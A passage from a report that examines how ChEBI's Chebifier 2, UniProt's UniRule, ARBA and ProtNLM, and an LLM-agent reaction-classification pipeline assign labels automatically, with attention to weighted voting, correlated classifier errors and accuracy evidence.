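Suppose a program with an F1 of 0.8 predicts no, and two networks, each with an F1 of 0.9, predict yes. The program's vote weighs 1 × 1.8 = 1.8. If both networks have an output of 0.9, their confidence is 0.8 and each vote weighs 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52. Together their votes weigh 3.04, so the answer is yes. If both have an output of 0.7, their confidence is only 0.4 and each vote weighs 0.76. Together their votes weigh 1.52, which is less than 1.8, so the answer is no. The networks need an output of about 0.74 to outvote the program.

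Adding 1 to F1 gives poor programs a lot of influence. A program with an F1 of 0.2 has a trust of 1.2, more than half that of a perfect one. If it returns yes and both networks return no, each with an output of 0.35, the networks' votes add up to 1.14 and the program's vote outweighs them. This is a problem because most of the programs' mistakes are false positives.

The software has changed since that paper. *An AI ensemble model for predicting chemical classes*, Chebifier's download page on PyPI, describes a version that by default gives every classifier a trust of 1, so a program with an F1 of 0.2 counts as much as a perfect one. Users can instead set trust to F1 to the power of 6.25, which gives weak classifiers almost no influence. Trust is then 0.52 at an F1 of 0.9, 0.25 at 0.8, and practically zero at 0.2.

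In the example where the networks' output is 0.7, the program outweighs the networks under both the original formula and the new default. With the 6.25 setting, the networks outweigh the program by 0.41 to 0.25. Anyone who uses Chebifier 2 as a second opinion should therefore record the version and settings along with the answer.

After the vote, Chebifier 2 removes contradictions. If it has predicted a class but not its parent, or two classes that cannot overlap, it compares the votes and changes the weaker result. The user gets a consistent set of classes, but nobody has investigated the disagreement. For the trust proposal, curators would need to see the individual votes, since they should look at cases such as a narrow win over two networks. Flügel and Mossakowski also object that no single classifier can explain the result of a weighted vote, which is why HyDI uses only one classifier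 for each class.

### Classes with only one vote

Chebifier 2 covers 1,722 classes. Both networks cover the same 1,528, and the other 194 have a single classifier each, which is ChemLog for 128 and an LLM-written program for 66. For those 66 classes, Chebifier 2 always uses the program's prediction, however low the program's F1 is, and has no other prediction to check it against. ClassyFire may cover some of these classes, although its classes differ from ChEBI's.

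Many of the 66 classes are probably small. Flügel and colleagues trained the networks only on classes with at least 50 members, while the LLM benchmark required only 25, so the programs with no other classifier to check them against may also have been tested on the fewest held-out members. A curator should check the answers from these programs first, and ChEBI should be slowest to mark the programs as trusted.

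Flügel and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the ensemble as a whole and left that evaluation to future work. Readers can look for a later evaluation in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Learning for Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, a longer preprint on Chebifier 2 from May 2026 that Flügel and Mossakowski cite.

### Are the classifiers independent?

A second classifier is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Mungall and colleagues considered building a cleaner training set from the labels that were the same in ChEBI, ClassyFire and Chebifier, but they warned that the three are not independent. ChEBI's curators use suggestions from ClassyFire, and Chebifier was trained on ChEBI.

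Suppose ClassyFire puts a molecule in the wrong class and a curator accepts the suggestion. The mistake is now a ChEBI label. A network trained on ChEBI can learn it, and an LLM may revise its program until the program reproduces it. All of these sources would then agree, so a check for conflicts between them would miss the mistake.

The scores for cations suggest that shared labels affect both methods. Cations are a simple class, yet the best programs had an F1 of only 0.78 and Chebifier had 0.81. These scores don't show how many errors each method copied from the labels.

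Janna Hastings worked on the LLM-written programs and both versions of Chebifier, and was an author of *ClassyFire* (Djoumbou Feunang, Eisner and colleagues, 2016). This overlap makes shared conventions more likely, though it is common in a small field and no sign of anything improper.

ChemLog is probably the most independent of the classifiers, because its developers started from definitions instead of fitting the rules to labels. *Defining Peptides in ChEBI*, for example, proposes more precise definitions for 67 classes related to peptides (short chains of amino acids). But other members of Chebifier 2 cover only 45 of ChemLog's classes, so ChemLog can rarely provide a second opinion.

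Mungall and colleagues describe the programs and Chebifier as complementary, partly because the two methods' F1 scores across classes are only moderately correlated. This shows that the methods do badly on different classes, but a conflict check depends on them making different mistakes on the same molecule, which the correlation doesn't measure.

### What correlated errors do to a conflict check

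Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of molecules. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula is:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. A million molecules would then have about 26,000 undetected errors, compared with 2,500 if the errors were independent.

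| Correlation | Both wrong, so no conflict | Exactly one wrong, so a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the undetected errors. The last column is more worrying in practice because it shows that conflicts become rarer as the correlation rises. A team that sees few conflicts might conclude that its classifiers are accurate when they are making the same mistakes.

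When classifiers make the same mistake, they don't conflict, so investigating conflicts cannot reveal it. To find such errors, curators would also have to check a random sample of the molecules on which the classifiers agree. The trust proposal does not include this check, and the 221-case review covered only disagreements between the programs and the labels.

Correlated errors make a second classifier less useful as a check, but they can help when an item has to pass several classifiers in a row. Flügel and Mossakowski give the example of a class ten levels down in the hierarchy, where a separate classifier at each level finds 95% of the true members. About 60% of the members pass all ten if the errors are independent, but 95% would pass if the same members failed at every level.

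### Programmers and LLMs make the same mistakes

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experiment on independent errors, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 people at two universities write programs from the same specification without working together. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

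They ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their errors had been independent. The programmers had worked separately but made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

LLMs have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% can't be used as ρ in the formula above because it counts only questions that both models got wrong.

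The three search programs in the first section that all missed the passage about cold bridging show how this can happen with LLM-written rules.

This affects the 221-case review too. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek wrote many of the programs, and models from the same three companies reviewed the disagreements. A belief about chemistry that these models share could appear both in a program and in the review that supports it.

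*Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (2026) describes a partial remedy for a similar problem, in which one LLM judged labels that another had produced. The judge was given the class definitions but not the first model's reasoning, so that reasoning could not influence its judgments. The researchers acknowledge that this does not fully remove the circularity. Both models could still make the same mistakes independently.

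In their preprint, Mungall and colleagues suggest letting AI agents repair the training labels while writing the programs. This could fix problems like the cation labels much faster. But if the same agent can change both the program and the label, agreement between them is no longer evidence that either is right. A person would have to approve the label changes, or someone would at least have to check them against a source that the agent can't edit.

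### ChEBI's current practice

In late 2025, people still decided where each new molecule belonged in ChEBI. The automatic checks that Malik and colleagues describe mostly concern the form of an entry. The submission software looks for duplicate structures, rejects names already taken and requires at least one parent class. Before each release, a tool called ROBOT checks the files for inconsistencies. It found 1,308 errors in the old files, mostly duplicate definitions and missing descriptions of the database itself, and none in the new ones.

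"Zero errors" doesn't mean that the classifications are right, because none of the listed checks compares a molecule's structure with the definition of its class. An entry that placed octadecanedioic acid under octadecane would probably pass them all, since it would have a unique structure, a unique name and a parent class.

Curation remains slow. Flügel and Mossakowski counted 62,002 fully checked entries in release 248, only 41 more than Malik and colleagues found four monthly releases earlier, though the two teams may have counted differently. By June 2026, EMBL-EBI's catalogue record for the database, *Chemical Entities of Biological Interest*, listed release 252 with 224,691 terms, including classes as well as molecules.

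Malik and colleagues plan to add automation to the tool for creating entries, but they don't mention LLM-written programs. They also want organisations that submit large collections to provide human curators for those collections, which would spread the work while still having a person check it.

In a 2026 newsletter, the OBO Foundry, which coordinates standards for ChEBI and many other biomedical ontologies, described AI support for curation as "under active discussion" and listed validation and reproducibility among the remaining challenges. Some members are already using AI, including PomBase, a fission yeast database that uses tools from Mungall and colleagues to speed up work on its ontologies.

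ChEBI does not appear to have marked any of the programs as trusted. The later paper describing ChEBI's curation does not mention them, although Malik and Noel O'Boyle were authors of both that paper and the proposal. So far, the programs have mainly helped people find mistakes in the database, such as those in the entries for octadecanedioic acid and L-isoleucic acid.

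## UniProt: expert-written and machine-mined rules that annotate proteins at scale

UniProt, the main public database of proteins, has let rules annotate its records unattended for more than a decade, while ChEBI has not yet let a program classify molecules on its own. Nobody approves the individual UniProt results. Curators wrote some of the rules, and data-mining software, rather than an LLM, found the rest.

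A protein is a chain of amino acids, which UniProt stores as a string of letters. An annotation is a statement about a protein, such as its name, its function or its location in the cell.

### Reviewed and unreviewed records

The database has two parts. Swiss-Prot contains the records that curators have reviewed, and TrEMBL contains the rest. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) lists 576,073 reviewed records as of November 2026. UniProt (2026) counted 202.6 million unreviewed records in January.

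The unreviewed part has since shrunk, because UniProt is moving redundant and lower-priority sequences to an archive. According to *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026), UniProt removed 125.9 million records in 2025. It marked another 58.8 million for removal in release 2026_02, which would leave about 141 million.

Swiss-Prot gained only 332 sequences between the last two releases. At that pace, curators would need more than 400,000 releases to review the rest of UniProt's sequences. Most of these proteins also have no published experiments for curators to read, since software predicted them from DNA and nobody is likely to study them in a laboratory.

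A reviewed record may rest on computational predictions that curators have evaluated rather than on experiments. Only 21.2% of Swiss-Prot records have direct evidence at the protein level that the protein exists. The latest release revised annotations in 506,048 reviewed records, far too many for people to have edited by hand in a few weeks, so software must be changing Swiss-Prot too.

### A rule for a Golgi protein

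UniRule is UniProt's system for curator-written rules. MacDougall, Volynkin and colleagues (2020) explain it in *UniRule* with a rule for COG6, a protein that helps maintain the Golgi apparatus, where cells sort and package other proteins.

The curator starts with a signature, a model that recognises a family of proteins by their sequences. InterPro, a partner database, collects signatures from many sources, and the one for COG6 is PF06419. The curator then adds conditions until the matching reviewed proteins have consistent annotations. The COG6 rule works like this:

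- If a protein matches PF06419, comes from a eukaryote (an organism whose cells have a nucleus) and has at most 900 amino acids, add the locations "Golgi apparatus membrane" and "Peripheral membrane protein".
- If it also comes from a fungus, add a description of its function in fungi.
- If it comes from any other eukaryote, add "Required for normal Golgi function".

The length limit excludes 4% of the unreviewed proteins that the rule would otherwise annotate. Other rules already covered some of these proteins, and their annotations would have conflicted with this rule's. Length limits also keep out fusion proteins, which combine parts of two different proteins. Some rules also compare each protein with a template sequence to mark the exact position of features such as an active site.

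Next, the software tests the rule on Swiss-Prot. A reviewed protein that meets the rule's conditions counts as a true positive if it has the annotation and as a false positive if not. UniProt accepts the rule only if its precision is at least 0.95 for every annotation. If 40 reviewed proteins meet the conditions, the rule passes with two false positives and fails with three.

An exception may be a protein whose annotation nobody has recorded yet, a problem that also affected the ChEBI benchmark. Curators can exclude individual exceptions from the count, usually because two records express the same fact in different words. This is reasonable, but it also lets curators remove evidence against rules they wrote.

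A rule only needs recall above zero, so it may miss most of the proteins it could describe. Because UniRule leaves a protein unannotated when no rule fits, high precision is much easier to reach than it was for the ChEBI programs, which had to return yes or no for every molecule.

Before release, the curator also sees a list of the unreviewed proteins that the rule would annotate and a list of the existing rules that cover any of them. The first list works much like log-only mode, showing which real records the rule would affect, and the second lets the curator check for conflicts.

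UniProt does not have to run a rule unattended just because it passes these tests. PROSITE, a database of protein patterns, documents an "auto" flag for this decision. Only rules with the flag can annotate proteins automatically, and the rest can only support a curator's manual work. Mungall and colleagues proposed a similar mark for trusted ChEBI programs.

### Running every rule again at each release

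At every release, UniProt runs all its rules on all its unreviewed records. In early 2020, it ran 6,496 UniRules on 178 million records in about an hour and a half, using 100 processor cores. The rules supplied 722 million annotations for 53 million proteins.

The tests also run again, flagging any rule that depends on a signature InterPro has changed or withdrawn, and any rule whose reviewed proteins no longer agree with one another. A curator then revises the rule or corrects the reviewed records. If neither works, the rule goes out of production until someone solves the problem. A UniRule can therefore go out of production when the evidence for it changes, even if nobody has edited the rule, whereas the ChEBI proposal has no equivalent process.

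Each annotation from a UniRule includes the rule's identifier and an evidence code, ECO:0000256. A reader can follow the identifier to a page that shows the rule's conditions and the reviewed proteins it is based on. The code comes from a shared vocabulary, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology, and means "match to sequence model evidence used in automatic assertion". An annotation that a curator took from an experiment has a different code and the number of the published paper.

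The identifier also helps curators fix the annotations from a bad rule. *Provenance and evidence in UniProtKB* (2010) gives a short database query that finds every protein whose name came from a particular rule. In 2020 the average UniRule annotated at least 8,000 proteins, so a curator who discovered a bad rule would need such a list.

### How often UniRules are right

MacDougall and colleagues measured the accuracy of UniRules using 3,575 records that curators reviewed between 2014 and 2019. They compared each record's annotations after review with those UniRules had given it in the previous release. Precision stayed close to 100% over the period, and recall rose by 8%.

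This is better evidence than the 0.95 test, because the proteins were unreviewed when the rules annotated them. Collecting it also takes little extra work, since the curators were going to review those records anyway. ChEBI could collect the same kind of evidence whenever a curator checks an imported molecule.

But the sample was not random. Curators usually choose proteins that someone has studied, and a rule is more likely to fail on an obscure protein that only distantly resembles the family. The curators could presumably also see the rule's annotations during review, which makes them more likely to keep a doubtful one. The difference between "close to 100%" and 100% also matters when there are 722 million annotations. An error rate of 1% would mean about 7 million wrong ones, and the 5% that the acceptance test allows would mean 36 million.

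### ARBA finds rules without a curator

Writing rules by hand is slow. The number of UniRules grew from 6,496 in early 2020 to 8,280 in mid-2022 (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *UniProt*). UniProt has therefore long used a second system that generates rules automatically.

The first was SAAS, the Statistical Automatic Annotation System. An earlier overview of the database, *UniProt*, describes SAAS as completely automatic and based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts proteins by asking a series of questions, such as whether they match a particular signature, and each path through the questions becomes a rule.

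In August 2020, the Association-Rule-Based Annotator (ARBA) replaced SAAS. It uses a technique that retailers made famous by finding products that customers buy together. ARBA looks for combinations of InterPro signatures and groups of organisms that tend to occur with an annotation. The usual measure of such a rule is its strength, which is the same as precision in UniRule's test.

Suppose 200 reviewed proteins match a signature and come from bacteria, and 198 of them have the annotation "binds zinc". The rule's strength is 198/200, or 0.99. Unlike in UniRule, the software also chooses the conditions, and a program that tries a huge number of combinations will find some that fit three or four proteins perfectly by chance. A mining system therefore needs to favour rules with many supporting records, and UniProt (2020) states that ARBA selects its models for "representativeness and coverage".

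ARBA learns only from reviewed records with manual annotations, as UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by ARBA machine learning models* (2021) explains. It doesn't train on unreviewed records, so it can't learn from its own earlier output in them.

Before ARBA learns rules for terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, it adds any missing general terms that follow from the specific ones in its training data. For example, a curator may have recorded that a protein binds zinc but not that it binds a metal. Without the general term, the protein would count as an exception to a correct rule about metal binding. ARBA's predictions of Gene Ontology terms carry the code ECO:0000501, which marks them as electronic annotations.

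ARBA regenerates its rules for each release, so if curators correct the reviewed records, the next set can change without anyone editing the rules. The rules are readable and each has a public page, so an outsider can inspect them. But no person has to judge whether the proteins under a rule make biological sense as a group, which is the first thing a UniRule curator considers.

UniProt has published much more about how many proteins ARBA annotates than about how accurate those annotations are. The 2020 announcement reported about 23,000 models that annotated more than 85 million proteins, including 35 million that previously had no annotation. The share of proteins with automatic annotation rose from 35% to 50%. By mid-2022, ARBA had 27,338 rules, and UniRule and ARBA together annotated 121 million records, or 53.4% of unreviewed records.

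Later, ARBA started using signatures from PANTHER, another collection of protein families. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that this "immediately" produced 9,141 new rules and nearly 120 million predictions. That is more rules than curators had written for UniRule up to 2022. None of these three publications gives a precision for ARBA or a benchmark like the one for UniRule, although the same method would work: UniProt could compare ARBA's annotations with what curators decide when they later review the record.

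The 53.4% figure dates from before UniProt removed well over 100 million records. It may still be roughly right, because both systems depend on InterPro signatures and the removals hardly changed the share of proteins that have one. By Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's counts, about 82% of records matched an InterPro entry in January 2026, as did the same share of the records UniProt planned to keep.

### ProtNLM names what the rules cannot

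Tens of millions of proteins matched no rule that could name them, so UniProt listed them only as "Uncharacterized protein". In 2022, UniProt began naming them with ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research that generates an English name from a protein's amino acid sequence. Unlike with a rule, nobody can look up the conditions that led to a name.

In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane, one of ProtNLM's developers, explains that the team trained it on names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL after removing or standardising unsuitable ones. Many TrEMBL names came from automatic systems, so ProtNLM can learn those systems' mistakes. ARBA avoids this by using only reviewed records.

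The review *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* summarises the developers' evaluation of ProtNLM. The model gave exactly the recorded name in 57% of test cases. Expert curators examined a sample of the others, from which the developers estimated that another 35% were correct. The remaining 8% could be neither confirmed nor ruled out. Curators were needed because a protein can have several correct names, so comparing answers only with the recorded name would have counted many good ones as errors.

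These test proteins already had names, but UniProt used ProtNLM on proteins that its other systems had failed to name, which are probably harder to name correctly. Gane acknowledges that when little is known about a protein, even a human may be unable to tell whether the prediction is right.

In one check, the developers examined about 1,500 uncharacterised proteins that ProtNLM had named Cas9, after the protein used in gene editing. They predicted the proteins' three-dimensional structures and searched for known proteins with similar shapes. Of the 100 proteins whose names had the highest confidence scores, 68 had a structure like Cas9, 16 resembled related Cas proteins, and the other 16 had no such structural support.

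ProtNLM gives each name a confidence score, with 1 as the highest. UniProt used ProtNLM's names for 49 million of the 56 million uncharacterised proteins, which suggests a filter, but neither the interview nor the review gives a minimum score. When UniProt introduced an improved version of ProtNLM later in 2022, it replaced an old name if the new one had a higher score. This comparison helps to choose between two names but does not guarantee that either is good enough.

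*Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* describes how UniProt records the source of each statement, which can be a paper, a rule or an algorithm. A reader can therefore learn that a name came from ProtNLM. At the time of the interview, however, the protein's page did not show ProtNLM's score. Users had to run the model in a separate online notebook to see the score and the model's top ten predictions.

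The number of ProtNLM names later fell from the original 49 million. Wu (2024), in *UniProt Knowledgebase to Enable AI/ML Readiness and Applications*, counted 28,972,944 in the first release of 2024. Some proteins may have left the database or received a name from a rule. According to the review of deep-learning tools, a newer version of ProtNLM also changed many doubtful names back to "uncharacterized protein".

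| | UniRule | ARBA | ProtNLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the annotation | Rules that curators write | Rules that software mines | A language model, with no rule |
| Number of rules | 8,280 (2022) | 27,338 (2022), with 9,141 added later from PANTHER | None |
| Proteins annotated | 53 million (2020) | 85 million (2020) | 29 million (2024) |
| Accuracy | Precision close to 100% on 3,575 records that curators later reviewed | No figure in the publications above | 57% exact names, another 35% estimated correct |

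UniProt has also rejected automated predictions. About 17% of its curated proteins have an annotated metal-binding site, compared with 3% of its unreviewed proteins. In 2022, UniProt invited outside teams to predict the missing sites and gave them a test set of a million proteins. All the submissions contained many false positives. UniProt ran its next competition on a larger platform.

Newer models write whole descriptions of what a protein does. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* reports that 27 biologists preferred its model's predictions to UniProt's curated entries 79% of the time. However, a biologist can prefer a fuller and clearer description without being able to tell whether it is true. The model also did worse on proteins unlike any in its training data.

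### How wrong annotations spread

Curators or software produce most protein annotations in any database by taking the result of an experiment on one protein and applying it to similar ones. If a second database then copies an annotation and applies it to proteins similar to those, each step takes the annotation further from the experiment. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* cites estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15% for the share of UniProt's proteins that have a link to experimental data.

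In the best-known measurement of the resulting errors, published in 2009, Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues checked 37 enzyme families with good experimental evidence in four public databases. Swiss-Prot had very few errors in most families, but TrEMBL and the two other databases had many. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports that up to 80% of the annotations in that study were wrong for some groups of related enzymes. It also describes a later study that used experiments and computation to check one type of enzyme, EC 1.1.3.15, in the enzyme database BRENDA and found that about 78% of the annotations were wrong.

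Neither figure is an error rate for today's UniProt. Both studies looked at particular enzymes, which are an unusually hard test because related enzymes often have similar sequences but different functions. Schnoes and colleagues also worked before ARBA and ProtNLM existed. The difference between curated and uncurated databases has persisted. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* looked for records that had merged several genes into one. In one species of fruit fly, a single record may combine seven separate enzymes. Such errors were less common in Swiss-Prot than in less curated databases.

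The review of biological databases describes a group of enzymes that were assigned the wrong function in the 1990s because someone misinterpreted the function of a related enzyme. The error spread between databases and publications for more than 20 years.

UniRule and ARBA limit this kind of copying within UniProt because both take their annotations from reviewed Swiss-Prot records, never from each other's output in TrEMBL. A mistake in Swiss-Prot can still reach millions of proteins, and the tests will not reveal it because they check the rules against Swiss-Prot. But once a curator corrects the reviewed record, the next release can correct the copies.

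### Whether visible provenance is enough

One defence of UniProt's approach is that users can check an unreviewed annotation before relying on it. The record is labelled "unreviewed", and each statement can be traced to its source. An answer on the biology forum Biostars, *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?*, gives an example. The evidence tag on one protein's name leads to an ARBA rule, whose page shows that the name depends on an enzyme number. The record's history also shows the protein's name before ARBA changed it. Anyone planning to spend months on that protein could find all this in a few minutes.

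The objection is that many people never look at the evidence tags. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* argues that non-specialists often underestimate how error-prone automatic annotation is, and warns that a company could pursue a drug target whose recorded function is wrong. Sandra Orchard, who leads one of UniProt's teams, says in EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* that a protein's name is the first thing people look for. Many users may look no further. None of these works measured how often users open the tags, so the objection rests mainly on how long known errors have persisted.

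A language model can imitate evidence tags without recording where an annotation came from. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write UniProt-style annotations, including evidence codes and the identifiers of published papers. Among its predictions that cited papers, 96.9% cited at least one that was not in the real record, and only 3.5% had any paper in common with it. UniProt's own tags don't have this problem, because the software that applies a rule also records which rule it applied. Users can't assume that the same kind of tag in another database or a model's output was produced this way.

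Provenance therefore helps UniProt repair its mistakes much more than it stops users from relying on them. Those repairs also don't reach copies that people have already made. Anyone who downloaded the database in late 2022 and never updated it still has the ProtNLM names that UniProt later withdrew. If they kept the names without the evidence tags, they can't tell which ones to check.

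## Reaction rules and Linux kernel checkers: pipelines that test their own rules

UniProt's rules still depend on people, because curators wrote the UniRules and reviewed the records that ARBA learns from. In two newer systems, language models write the rules, automatic tests accept or reject them, and other language models judge some of the results. One system sorts chemical reactions into named types, and the other looks for bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones.

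### Labelling reactions without curators

Chemists name types of reaction, such as Suzuki coupling, and programs that plan how to make a drug use these types to organise chemical knowledge. The standard classifier is NameRXN, a commercial tool to which experts have been adding rules for more than a decade. In *Agentic generation of verifiable rules for deterministic, self-expanding reaction classification* (released in July 2026), Daniel Armstrong and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL describe a pipeline that creates both the classes and the rules.

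The reactions come from US patents. Armstrong and colleagues grouped them by template, a description of which bonds change that software extracts from each reaction, and took up to five examples from each of 42,125 groups. Five agents, each an LLM with its own instructions, then processed the groups:

1. The hierarchy agent picks one of 68 broad classes.
2. The detailed agent looks for the best match among the narrower classes below it.
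3. The verifier checks that choice against the reaction, without seeing the detailed agent's reasoning. If even the broad class is wrong, the group leaves the pipeline.
4. If only the narrow class is wrong, the generator proposes a new one. It can add classes but not change existing ones.
5. The aggregator merges duplicate proposals and adds the rest to the hierarchy, where later groups can use them.

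The hierarchy grew from 68 to 14,073 classes without human curation. The paper's supplement lists a starting vocabulary of about 2,000 entries, so the agents may have added closer to 12,000. When two proposals use the same code for different names, the software marks the affected groups for a person to resolve, because merging them automatically could combine different kinds of chemistry.

The pipeline copies each group's label to all reactions with the same template. This turned 179,495 sampled reactions into 665,901 labelled ones, but it also means one wrong decision mislabels a whole group. The main text lists Gemini 3 while the supplement lists Gemini 2.5, so anyone rerunning the pipeline would need to check which models it used.

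### Rules that have to produce the right molecule

Each rule is a SMIRKS pattern, a line of text that describes how atoms and bonds change in a reaction. Software can apply the pattern to the starting materials and compare the result with the product in the patent. The writing loop works like this:

1. The LLM receives the most common templates in a class, with example reactions, and writes one or more patterns.
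2. The patterns have to produce the right product for more than half of the examples. Otherwise the LLM sees the failures and tries again, up to three times.
3. The software runs each pattern on the reactions in other classes. If the pattern produces the right product there too, that counts as a false positive.
4. The LLM receives up to 20 of these false positives, along with up to 10 reactions that the pattern still has to match, and narrows the pattern.
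5. If the new version keeps less than 80% of the original recall, the software restores the old one. The LLM gets up to three rounds.

The 80% limit stops the LLM from removing false positives by writing a pattern that matches almost nothing, but a pattern can still lose up to a fifth of its recall.

Checking the product is a stronger test than anything in the ChEBI loop, because the product comes from the patent and doesn't depend on a label. A pattern that gets the chemistry wrong will usually fail it. But the test can't determine the name of the reaction. Buchwald-Hartwig amination and nucleophilic aromatic substitution, for example, can form the same bond between the same two groups, so a pattern for one also fits the other. Armstrong and colleagues picked out 16 such pairs by hand and accepted either name in their evaluation.

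The false positives in step 3 do depend on the labels. If the agents put a reaction in the wrong class, the loop counts a correct match as a false positive and narrows a good pattern. Similarly, a missing label in ChEBI led an LLM to add a wrong minimum chain length.

### The order of the rules

A reaction can match several patterns, and the classifier returns the class of the first match. Suppose the pattern for class A also matches 100 reactions in class B, while the pattern for class B matches 3 reactions in class A. Checking A first would misclassify 100 reactions, compared with 3 if B were checked first.

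Armstrong and colleagues counted these overlaps for all 4,964 patterns, which took about 3.3 billion tests, and then searched for a good order. The order they chose removed 95.8% of the false positives. With the same patterns in random order, the share of correct answers at the third level of the hierarchy fell from 90.1% to 70.5%.

This makes it harder to approve rules one at a time. A new pattern near the top of the list can change the answers for reactions that patterns further down used to handle, so whoever adds a rule has to test the whole list again.

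### Accuracy on held-out patents

The classifier has two modes. In the hybrid mode, a small neural network predicts a class, and the software tries the exact templates in the same third-level class. It gives an answer only if one of those templates produces the right product. The other mode uses the ordered patterns without the neural network.

Only the second mode uses rules that an LLM wrote. The hybrid mode uses 44,449 templates that ordinary software extracted from the patents, and the LLMs supplied only their labels. The well-known types, such as Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, are at the third level of the hierarchy, where the results were:

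| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid, natural mix of reactions | 97.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Hybrid, one reaction per template | 94.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| LLM-written patterns, natural mix | 85.9% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| LLM-written patterns, one per template | 75.0% | 11.4% | 13.6% |

The last two columns follow from the two accuracy figures Armstrong and colleagues report, one for all reactions and one for those that got an answer. They write that the hybrid's remaining errors are mostly missing answers, which is true when each template counts once. In the natural mix, however, wrong answers outnumber missing ones.

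"Correct" here means that the classifier gave the same label as the agents. Every held-out reaction shares a template with reactions in the training set, and its label came from that template. As with ChEBI, a held-out test can't expose mistakes that the training and test labels share. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that these tests measure internal consistency.

The figures for the LLM-written patterns may also be slightly too high, because Armstrong and colleagues chose the order using all the reactions in the database, apparently including the held-out ones.

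### A language model judges the labels

Armstrong and colleagues estimated how many labels were wrong by training a neural network on part of the data and looking for labels in the rest that contradicted its confident predictions. This flagged 2.19% of the LLM labels and 0.59% of NameRXN's. The method can find isolated mistakes, but not ones that the agents make every time.

Some of the flagged labels could be reasonable, because two classes may overlap. In a test set of 30,802 reactions, the network flagged 600. The researchers then had an LLM judge decide which of these conflicts were real errors, and 102 remained, or 0.33% of the test set.

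They compare this with NameRXN's 0.59% and suggest that the labels may be as reliable as those of human experts. But no judge reviewed NameRXN's flagged labels, so the 0.59% still includes any overlapping classes. The like-for-like comparison, 2.19% against 0.59%, favours NameRXN.

This check is partly circular, because the judge and the agents were trained on similar chemistry data and may make the same mistakes. The judge also worked only from the definitions of the two classes, many of which the pipeline had created, so it could decide whether the classes overlap but not which one the reaction belongs to.

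The published list of decisions counts a conflict between esterification and amidation as "fair", although one makes an ester and the other an amide. It also counts a conflict between making a six-membered ring and making a five-membered one as fair. A reaction could occasionally do both, but in most such cases one of the labels must be wrong. The supplement puts 487 of the 600 flagged reactions in the fair group. If a quarter of those 487 were real errors, the error rate would be about 0.7%, more than double the published estimate.

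### Abstention and the fallback

Patents up to 2016 do not cover all of today's chemistry, so Armstrong and colleagues also tested the classifier on 9,296 reactions from academic papers published in 2025 or later. These reactions had no expert labels, so the team could measure only coverage, the share of reactions that got any label. The hybrid mode covered 64.0%, the LLM-written patterns 68.3% and NameRXN 89.3%.

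When no rule fits, the classifier returns "OtherReaction". This abstention is safer than a guess because the user can see that the answer is missing. A wrong label looks like a right one, so a synthesis-planning program would use it without warning. An abstention can go to a chemist or to a slower, better classifier.

This works only if someone handles the abstentions. A database that left them out would lose about a third of these reactions, mostly the unusual ones.

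Armstrong and colleagues sent the abstentions back to the five agents, which labelled 2,911 of the 2,990 reactions they processed and raised total coverage to 95.3%. That is higher than NameRXN's coverage, but less impressive because a system that can create new classes can find a label for almost anything. In this run, which also included 960 more complicated reactions, 37% of the groups needed a new class.

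Some of the new classes are clearly real. One covers reactions that attach selenium next to a carbonyl group. Chemists have used them since the 1970s, but they rarely appear in drug patents, probably because regulators limit selenium in medicines.

### Three chemists grade 69 reactions

Finding out whether the labels were right took human experts. Three chemists each graded the same 69 reactions from the recent papers. For each one they saw the LLM label and the NameRXN label in random order, without knowing which was which. Averaged over the three, the grades were:

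| | Reactions | Correct | Acceptable but imprecise | Wrong | Not applicable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM labels, all | 69 | 82.6% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Covered by existing rules | 47 | 90.1% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Newly labelled by the agents | 22 | 66.7% | 7.6% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| NameRXN | 69 | 61.8% | 17.9% | 7.2% | 13.0% |

The LLM labels were correct much more often than NameRXN's, but the two were wrong about equally often. Most of NameRXN's shortfall came from labels that were too general and from "not applicable" cases, which were probably reactions it could not name. A user who wants detail would prefer the LLM labels, but one who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels has no clear reason to switch.

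The chemists agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.40), so the results partly depend on who did the grading. The sample is also small, especially the 22 newly labelled reactions.

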